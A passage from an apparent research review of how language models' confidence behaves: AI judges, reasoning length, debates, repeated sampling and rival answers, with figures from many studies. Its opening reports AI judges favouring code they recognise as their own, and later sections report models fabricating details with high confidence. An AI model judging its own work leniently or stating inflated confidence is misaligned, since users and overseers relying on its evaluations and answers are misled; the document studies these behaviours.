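On the coding tasks, judges still favoured their own work when all the outputs were highly predictable. Recognition made a much bigger difference. Judges were lenient towards code they identified as theirs, and stricter than usual towards their own code when they didn't recognise it. The other tasks give weaker support. Among predictable outputs, self-preference was tiny for medical conversations and absent for following instructions, where recognition also made no clear difference.

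The comparison is somewhat biased against predictability. A quarter of all outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own text may still be the most predictable part of it. Recognition may itself depend on predictability, if a judge identifies its own text by how likely it would have been to write the same thing.

The link with recognition is also only a correlation. A judge might both identify code as its own and pass it because the code looks correct. Researchers can rule this out by changing a text's apparent author but not the text itself, as the experiments on ownership bias did for confidence in factual answers.

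## Whether confidence rises as a model writes more in support of its answer

A model can also repeat a claim to itself when it reasons at length before answering or argues a case over several turns, because it adds text to its context window that supports one conclusion. New arguments in that text can justify a change in confidence, so we can't call a rise an error without a standard for how much confidence should change.

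### The expected-change test

A rational reasoner can't expect in advance that further thought will raise their confidence in a claim. If they expected to be more confident in ten minutes, they would already have reason to be more confident now. In symbols, where p(t) is confidence at time t and E is the average over everything that might come to light next:

E[ p(t+1) | p(t) ] = p(t)

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answer to a sum and is about to check it. A right answer passes the check 90% of the time, and a wrong one 50% of the time.

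- The check passes with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, and confidence rises to 0.54 / 0.74 ≈ 0.73.
- The check fails with probability 0.26, and confidence falls to 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 0.23.
- The average afterwards is 0.74 × 0.73 + 0.26 × 0.23 ≈ 0.60, the same as before.

A model's confidence rises in about three cases out of four, so a rise in one piece of reasoning is not a sign of error. Rises are suspicious only if they add up to more than the falls over many questions, and even then the model may have started out underconfident.

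The test also needs a claim chosen in advance. Suppose a model starts with 50% confidence in each of two options and always ends up 80% confident in one of them, choosing each equally often. Its confidence in the option it chooses always rises by 30 percentage points, but its average confidence in either option stays at 50%. An experiment that tracks confidence in the final answer throughout the reasoning will therefore find a rise even in a perfectly rational model.

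*Martingale Score* (2025) turns the standard into a measurement by fitting a line to a model's beliefs before and after reasoning:

change in belief = a + b × starting belief

For a rational reasoner, b should be zero. A positive b means the model's starting belief predicts how it will change, with high beliefs tending to rise relative to low ones. But b would also be zero for a model that added ten points to every belief, so the average change matters too. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports early, temporary departures from the martingale property in models' reasoning, but it measured them in numerical representations of the text, not in confidence.

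### Debates in which both sides expect to win

The clearest failure of the test comes from debates. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, set ten models against each other in 60 debates on six policy motions. The researchers assigned the sides. Each model wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. In further sets of debates, each model faced a copy of itself. The average stated chances were:

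| Debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.92% | 77.67% | 83.26% |
| Copies of one model | 64.08% | 69.07% | 75.20% |
| Copies that could see each other's estimates | 63.50% | 69.43% | 74.15% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.00% | 55.77% | 57.08% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning should add up to 100%. In debates between different models, they added up to about 167% by the end, and in 61.7% of those debates both sides put their chances above 75%. Each model gave its estimate before seeing its opponent's latest speech, so the two sides could reasonably disagree in a particular debate. This can't explain overconfidence across all the debates, because half of all debaters lose, and well-calibrated estimates must therefore average 50% whatever information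 each side has.

This result avoids the problems that affect many other experiments. The claim "I will win" was fixed in advance, and the estimates already averaged well over 50%, so there was no underconfidence to correct. The result also doesn't depend on knowing who won, which matters because the AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried often disagreed with each other and with themselves.

The cause is less clear. After the opening, a model could see only its own speech, and by its last estimate it could see three of its own and two of its opponent's. Confidence rose even though the share of opposing text had grown from nothing to about 40%. Seeing even one earlier answer of its own can make a model more confident, so seeing three speeches might have a larger effect. However, the models were also playing advocates, and a model that has just written a speech for its side may still be arguing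 for that side when it states its chances of winning. The models were also predicting a verdict, which is different from being confident that a claim is true.

Average confidence rose less, by 3.05 points from 67.03% to 70.08%, when the prompt told models to consider why their opponent could win. Telling models that they faced a highly skilled debater, which was actually another copy of the same model, reduced the rise from about 11 points to 6.7. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and stronger ones may do better.

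### Answers that the reasoning has already given away

Reasoning has a more mechanical effect on token probabilities. Once a model has written "so the pencil is 3 inches long", it is almost certain to give "3" as its final answer, whether or not that length is correct.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability of the answer's tokens for both right and wrong answers. It did not consistently raise the agreement among ten answers to the same question, or P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

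The inflated probabilities were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The table gives this separation for Qwen3-VL 8B, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance:

| Measure | Maths, no reasoning | Maths, with reasoning | Pet breeds, no reasoning | Pet breeds, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.710 | 0.231 |
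| P(True) | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.709 | 0.314 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.525 | 0.264 |

On the maths problems, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4% with reasoning, so the answers improved while their probabilities became less informative.

To test the explanation, Welch and colleagues replaced every mention of the final answer in the reasoning with a placeholder and recalculated the answer's probability. On general-knowledge questions about images, this raised the separation from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On the maths problems, hiding the answer raised the separation only from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning, presumably because the working still points to the answer.

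In another test, Welch and colleagues had the model reason and answer again over several turns with all its earlier attempts in view. From the second answer on, the model gave its answer a probability close to 1, but they say its accuracy was not improving. This is a very strong effect of self-repetition, but the measure is bound to show one because, after reasoning, the probability of the answer mostly reflects how well it follows from the text before it. The finding doesn't show that the model would also state a higher confidence or judge the claim truer.

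The wording of the reasoning may matter too. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases that were associated with a high probability for the chosen answer in nine models. In two of the models, these phrases included hesitant words such as "perhaps" and "wait". Telling models to avoid the phrases most closely linked to high confidence reduced calibration error in seven of the nine, which Ozaki and colleagues take as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence. But telling models to use those phrases also reduced the error in five. The instruction to avoid them also cut one model's accuracy from 62.0% to 25.1%, so it affected much more than word choice.

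### Giving a model more time to think

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue mathematically that long reasoning causes overconfidence. They assume that a model settles on a hypothesis at the start and never changes it, that each further token is more likely than the last to support that hypothesis, and that stated confidence rises with the share of supporting tokens. It follows that confidence rises with length while accuracy stays the same. This conclusion nearly restates the assumptions, and Hiremath and Hiremath note that real models can switch hypotheses partway through.

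Their own data show a model doing so. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 trick questions with four different instructions about how much to reason. Adding the reported accuracy to the reported gap gives the average stated confidence:

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
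| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

Between the conditions with no reasoning and the most reasoning, confidence rose by 3 points and accuracy by 28, so overconfidence halved. Hiremath and Hiremath nevertheless conclude that a little reasoning makes calibration worse, because the expected calibration error they report is highest (0.104) with two or three sentences of reasoning. Their calibration errors can't be right if they cover the same answers, because an expected calibration error can't be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was at least 0.245. Only 42% of responses across the study contained both a usable answer and a usable confidence. A model that hedges is less likely to give a number, so the stated confidences are probably too high.

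The evidence is better for factual questions, where thinking longer can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the length of reasoning in 14 models and told most of them to answer only if they were sure. Accuracy did not improve consistently with longer reasoning. At high effort, the share of questions in the SimpleQA benchmark that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points, and 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

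When longer reasoning leads a model to answer questions it used to decline, the model is behaving as if its confidence had crossed some threshold, although Zhao and colleagues did not ask models how confident they were. In one example, gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", inventing details in between. Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model instead made fewer errors with longer reasoning, mostly because they declined more often.

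Zhao and colleagues also describe signs of confirmation bias. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b's eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through its reasoning, and at high effort 17.2% of the way through. But its reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so if these cases lengthened as much as the rest, the wrong answer appeared later, after about three times as many tokens. The text after the answer first appeared grew even more, and much of it repeated the answer.

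Training a model to reason at length may have a similar effect. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained on long reasoning. On two sets of factual questions, the ordinary model left 2,492 questions unanswered and the reasoning version left 76, but accuracy on SimpleQA rose only from 5.3% to 7.3%. On competition mathematics, however, the same training cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.752 to 0.240, largely because the model got far more answers right.

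### Why longer reasoning often goes with lower confidence

Several of these results seem to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that models state higher confidence when their reasoning is shorter or less elaborate. Welch and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured confidence with token probabilities, P(True) and agreement, even after allowing for whether the answer was right.

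These comparisons are between different questions, and hard questions produce both long reasoning and low confidence. Suppose a model starts an easy question at 85% confidence and ends at 90% after writing 200 tokens, then starts a hard one at 50% and ends at 60% after 2,000 tokens. Writing more raised its confidence both times, and by more on the hard question. But a researcher who saw only the final figures would find that confidence was 30 points lower on the question with ten times as much reasoning.

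Researchers can remove the effect of difficulty by comparing a model's confidence at different points in its reasoning about the same problem. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with problems that have many solutions, such as finding every possible course timetable under a set of constraints. They interrupted the reasoning after a set number of rounds of reflection, made the model answer, and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. As reflection continued, the model found more of the solutions and its stated confidence fell.

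This is good evidence that writing more doesn't always make a model more confident. But the confidence was about whether the list of solutions was complete, and finding another solution proves that the previous list was incomplete. The task therefore keeps providing evidence against overconfidence, which trying to remember the year a prize was awarded does not.

In a full version of the test, researchers would pause the model's reasoning at a set point, ask for the probability of each of several fixed answers, and then continue the reasoning many times from that point. Each answer's average probability later in those runs should match its earlier probability. Researchers would also have to include the runs that had already finished. Models probably stop sooner when they are sure, so averaging only the runs still going would make confidence seem to fall.

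### Asking the same question again

A model can also repeat itself across separate conversations. Developers often ask it the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign that they are correct.

A model's answers all come from the same weights, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, three further attempts will all repeat it 73% of the time. More attempts give a better estimate of how readily the model produces an answer, which is the counterpart of availability, but the model can keep repeating an error however many attempts it makes.

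Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared two measures of confidence on 99 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. One was the confidence the model stated along with its answer, and the other was the answer's agreement with three further answers. For each measure, they calculated how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. The result for stated confidence was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. All three further answers repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

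These scores are uncertain because there were so few errors. Three attempts also allow only four levels of agreement, which leaves many right and wrong answers tied. Welch and colleagues used ten attempts and found that agreement was the best measure on maths problems once the model reasoned. The type of question may explain part of the difference. Mistakes in a long calculation can differ between attempts, while a false belief about a boxer is likely to come up every time. Consistent with this, agreement did worse than P(True) when the models had to recognise pet breeds.

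Meyer and colleagues also found that rewording the request for confidence changed the stated value by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, even though the answer stayed the same. One round of debate raised confidence by a similar amount, about 5 points, so any experiment that tracks confidence over time needs to use the same wording throughout.

### Returning a model's articles to it

Models increasingly read text written by models, so a claim can also return to a model through its own published output. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this with four models and 12 facts, each paired with a false alternative. In every round, two writers running on the same model wrote short articles from source material containing three false accounts for every true one. From the third round, one group of writers also received the two articles from the previous round, while a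 comparison group received outside accounts of the same length.

After five rounds, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when articles were reused as sources, compared with 85 of 96 in the other group, a difference of 7.29 percentage points. But only 14 of the 96 endorsed the claim, compared with 22 in the other group, a difference of 8.33 points. In one case about a NASA briefing, all eight final articles still mentioned the wrong city, but only as something other people had reported.

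Endorsement fell, whereas it should have risen if returning a model's own words made it surer of them. The experiment is a weak test of that, because Liu classified what the articles said and did not measure confidence, and nothing marked the returned articles as the model's own. Endorsement may also have fallen because these writers saw fewer outright assertions of the false version. Three-quarters of the outside accounts that the returned articles replaced gave that version, while the returned articles often only reported it.

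The rise in false claims is also uncertain, because six of the seven additional articles came from one model, Kimi K2.6, and the other models already included the false claim almost every time. Removing the false details from the returned articles made little difference to whether the next articles let the claim stand. Of 48 articles, 35 did so before the removal and 36 after, and in a repeat the count was 36 in both cases. The writers could still find the details in the outside sources.

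## Why a model can rate several incompatible answers as likely

A model may become more confident in a claim without seeing it repeated, because the question itself presents the claim once. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, imagine a model that knows nothing about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan. If a user asks how likely it is that he was born in 1980, the model might answer 60%. It might also answer 60% for 1990 in a separate conversation. He can't have been born in both years, so the two probabilities should total no more than 100%, but they total 120%.

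Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that a model's confidence in a claim rises because the claim is in the context window. They expect the effect to be strongest when the model has little knowledge for or against the claim.

### Adding up the confidence in rival answers

If exactly one of several rival answers is true, their probabilities should add up to one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used this rule to test their hypothesis on 1,000 trivia questions. They had Qwen3 8B produce ten candidate answers to each question, measured P(True) for each candidate in a separate prompt, and added up the results.

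If a model could detect its own ignorance, its total confidence across the candidate answers would be near one when its main answer was right and near zero when it was wrong. If its errors were firm misconceptions, the totals would be similar in both cases. Suggestibility predicts a higher total when the main answer is wrong, and both the mean and the median were higher in that case. Some wrong answers had totals near zero, so the model sometimes rejected every candidate. Many right answers had totals above one, perhaps because they were lucky guesses. GPT-4.1 showed the same trend on harder questions.

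The totals don't show that the model was more confident in each candidate. When a model knows an answer, many of its ten candidates may be different wordings of it, which the researchers counted only once. When it is guessing, the candidates are more likely to be different answers. A model that gave every candidate 90% would therefore have higher totals on the questions it got wrong.

Some models come close to giving every answer a high rating. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added up the model's ratings of the distinct answers to each question, and the total differed from one by an average of 5.06 for stated confidence and 4.13 for P(True). Ratings can't add up to less than zero, so most of this difference must come from totals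 far above one. Matta and colleagues attribute this to saturation, where nearly all the ratings are at the extremes of the scale.

The answer format also affects a model's stated confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it chose a number. The percentages a model gives to incompatible answers may therefore add up to a high total partly because it tends to choose high numbers.

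Inconsistency between ratings can still be a useful warning. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models obeyed the law of total probability, which requires the probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities under each possible hidden circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Consistency varied about 4.5-fold between models, and persistent inconsistency on an item was a sign that the model's probability was wrong. Inconsistency had no relation to how long the model reasoned.

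### Correcting for the total

Wang and Stengel-Eskin turned the total into a correction. They assume that suggestibility multiplies a model's confidence in every rival answer to a question by about the same factor. If so, dividing by the total removes it:

corrected confidence = c₀ / max( 1, c₀ + Σ cᵢ × uᵢ × dᵢ )

Here c₀ is the model's confidence in its main answer and cᵢ is its confidence in rival i. The model generates the rivals itself and rates each one in a separate prompt. If they all appeared in one prompt, the model could use simple arithmetic to make the numbers add up, which would hide the inconsistency.

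The weights uᵢ and dᵢ come from a small, separate model that judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another. uᵢ discounts duplicates, so two wordings of the same rival answer count for about half each. dᵢ discounts rivals that are compatible with the main answer. Without these weights, the calibration error of Qwen3 8B's corrected ratings would have been 0.358 instead of 0.171.

Suppose the model gives 0.6 to its main answer and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to three distinct alternatives. Dividing by the total, 2.0, lowers confidence in the main answer to 0.30. If the ratings were only 0.2 and 0.1, dividing by their total of 0.3 would raise the first to 0.67. To prevent this, the formula never divides by less than one, since a low total may just mean that the right answer isn't among the candidates.

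The last step averages the corrected rating with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one. If that share is 0.50, the final confidence in the example is (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.40. The rating and the share contain different information, because the answer Qwen3 8B was most likely to produce was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

Qwen3 8B was asked what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. It answered "A gun" with a P(True) of 1.00, but also gave 1.00 to a bomb, a stash of drugs and a jar of pickled gherkins. Dividing by the weighted total of 5.91 lowered confidence in the gun to 0.17. The reference answer is a machine gun, so the correction penalised an answer that was nearly right. It also couldn't show whether the model favoured the gun or the bomb, because both ratings were already at the top of the scale.

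The correction nevertheless improved calibration. The table shows the expected calibration error on trivia questions for the open models and on harder factual questions for GPT-4.1 and Gemini:

| Model | P(True) | After dividing by the total | After averaging with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.065 |
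| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

Division alone made Qwen3 32B worse, and averaging undid part of the gain in Qwen3 1.7B. But the full method beat plain P(True) in every model. Besides lowering confidence, it raised the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one from 0.817 to 0.879 in Qwen3 8B, and from 0.644 to 0.786 in GPT-4.1.

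The results were weaker without access to token probabilities. When GPT-4.1 listed the rival answers itself and stated a percentage for each, calibration error was 0.161, but a right answer got a higher score than a wrong one only 60.5% of the time. This version mostly lowered the model's confidence and did little to make that confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Support theory

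People's probabilities can also add up to more than one. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994), which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give its formula for the judged probability of A when the alternative is B:

P(A, B) = s(A) / ( s(A) + s(B) )

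Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone judges one of several possibilities, B is "not A", and people give this group less support than the total they would give its members separately. Suppose four possibilities each have a support of 1, but whenever one is judged, the other three together get only 1.5 instead of 3. Each possibility then has a judged probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.40, and the four probabilities add up to 1.60.

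Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found almost exactly this total among 52 physicians. Each read about the same heart attack patient and judged one of four prognoses:

- dying in hospital: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
- living between one and ten years: 55%
- living more than ten years: 69%

The averages add up to 164%. The theory predicts a total of 100% when there are only two possibilities, because nothing is lumped together. Medical students who estimated the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay averaged 78%, and others who estimated the chance that he would die averaged 21%, for a total of 99%.

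A prompt that shows a model only one candidate answer also leaves the alternatives unspecified. Redelmeier and colleagues suggested that doctors could reduce overconfidence by spelling out the alternatives. The correction for models similarly accounts for the alternatives, but does so with arithmetic.

The parallel with support theory is only partial. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two systems on 160 items, each with a text and three possible labels, such as one sentence implying another, contradicting it or doing neither. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave the three labels probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, as support theory would predict. Qwen3.8-27B did not show this pattern. Another of the theory's main predictions is that an event will be judged more likely when the question lists its parts, but neither system showed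 this effect.

The models' probabilities also did not reliably add up to one when there were only two possibilities. Li and colleagues asked models whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. For Qwen3.8-27B, the two probabilities fell short of one by 0.264 on average when measured from token probabilities, but exceeded it by 0.054 when the model stated them. People may not differ clearly from models in this respect, since Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found human totals both above and below one with two possibilities.

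Knowledge also seems to affect people and models differently. Brenner and Koehler describe a study in which people judged how likely each of five murder suspects was to be guilty, and the total of those probabilities rose when the description implicated every suspect more strongly. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found higher totals where models apparently had less knowledge. The two findings are not exact opposites, though, because the extra evidence in the murder case supported all five suspects, whereas knowing a birth year supports one answer and rules out the rest.

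Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, favour another account, in which people and models combine each judgment with the same prior expectation. If that prior pulls every answer halfway towards 50%, four possibilities with a probability of 25% each get 37.5%, for a total of 150%, while two possibilities still add up to 100%. This could explain why many modest ratings add up to a high total, but not why two birth years get 60% each, because at most one of them could have started above 50%, and a pull towards 50% would not lift the other above it. It also can't explain why a gun and a bomb both get 1.00, since the pull would lower those ratings.

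### Plausibility, inference or deference

A model might rate each answer by how much it resembles a correct one. This would be representativeness, which substitutes plausibility for probability, and the plausibilities of incompatible answers need not add up to one. This explanation fits GPT-4.1's answers about how many years a certain scholar served as Mufti of Tunisia. The model stated 80% or 100% confidence in every whole number from 1 to 10, all of which look reasonable. The explanation fits the cello question less well, since Qwen3 8B gave 0.01 to a pair of binoculars, which seem a more natural thing for a character in a spy film to hide than pickled gherkins. A proper test would measure resemblance separately, as Kahneman and Tversky did for occupations.

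The ratings could also be a reasonable inference. Wang and Stengel-Eskin note that the behaviour "may not be strictly irrational", because each prompt supplies different information. Suppose an actor is equally likely to have been born in any of 40 years, and people who propose a year are right 60% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong year at random:

- The starting odds for 1980 are 1 to 39.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / (0.40 / 39) = 58.5.
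- The new odds are 58.5 / 39 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

The same calculation gives 60% for 1990 in a conversation where somebody proposes 1990. The ratings for 1980 and 1990 are consistent because each applies to a different conversation, one in which someone has suggested that year.

This defence works only if the suggestions come from a trustworthy source. The prompts called each answer only a "candidate answer", and most of the candidates were wrong. A model would have to treat candidates as almost never wrong to give many of them 100% confidence. Researchers could test the defence by telling the model that a program picked the candidate at random from ten rival answers. The defence would fail if the model's confidence stayed at 60%.

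Redelmeier and colleagues considered the same defence for people, that being asked about an outcome hints that it is likely, and rejected it as a full explanation. The physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other prognoses, so the question gave them no hint about which was likely. The students' total of 99% also counts against the defence, since a hint should have raised both of their judgments and therefore the total.

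The third explanation is that a model defers to whatever the prompt contains. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that models trained to please users may accept a claim because they cannot refute it, a fallacy known as the argument from ignorance. Simple deference would raise the rating of every candidate, but Qwen3 8B's ratings in the cello case ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. Qwen3.8-27B also answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of Li and colleagues' 480 pairs, where a deferential model would have answered "yes" to both. However, those prompts included the text needed to judge the statement, and deference should matter most when the model lacks that information.

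Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are less confident in an answer when it appears in the user's message than when it appears in their own turn, which is also hard to explain by simple deference to the user. Even so, the lower confidence could still be more than the evidence supports.

### Unfamiliar names and invented facts

Context already had more influence on older models when they had learned less about the subject. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) put statements such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before questions about real and invented people, places and other entities. For each entity, they measured how much the statements changed the model's next-token probabilities on average. In the model they studied most closely, the changes were smaller for entities that appeared more often in the training data.

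The models were Pythia base models, so this kind of sensitivity doesn't require post-training that rewards agreement, though such training may add to it. We would also expect a careful reasoner to be more sensitive when an entity is unfamiliar, since they should rely more on a report when they have no other information. Du and colleagues measured changes in the probabilities of answers, not stated confidence or P(True).

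Stated confidence can be highest where a model has no knowledge. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, gave four open models with between 4 and 8 billion weights 100 answerable questions and 100 that had no answer, such as questions about invented people and diseases. The chance that an accurate response had higher stated confidence than an inaccurate one was only 28% to 36%, whereas confidence unrelated to accuracy would give 50%. Confidence was highest for questions about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, and lower for questions that nobody could answer, such as when it will rain next Thursday.

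Both findings are hard to explain with a simple rule that familiarity raises confidence. Under that rule, models should be least confident about things that don't exist, because the training text can't have made them familiar. The rule also doesn't predict that a statement in the prompt will matter most for the least familiar entities.

A more careful version of the fluency view can explain Du and colleagues' result. One mention may make an unknown name much more predictable and a famous one hardly more so, and confidence might depend on that increase. Mason and Anand's result is harder to explain. They suggest that fabrications come with high confidence because they are fluent, but they also found that entropy, the uncertainty in the model's probabilities as it picks each token, was generally higher for fabrications. Entropy distinguished fabrications from accurate answers with a score of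 0.757, where 0.5 is chance. The models' stated confidence was therefore higher for text they had produced with less certainty. Only invented citations fitted the fluency explanation, since models wrote them with lower entropy than real ones.

The inversion may not hold for larger models or ordinary questions. Half of the test questions were designed to provoke fabrication, and a correct "I don't know" may have come with low stated confidence, which would exaggerate the effect. A question about an invented syndrome also implies that the syndrome exists. If the models answered as if it did, their high confidence could be another case of suggestibility.
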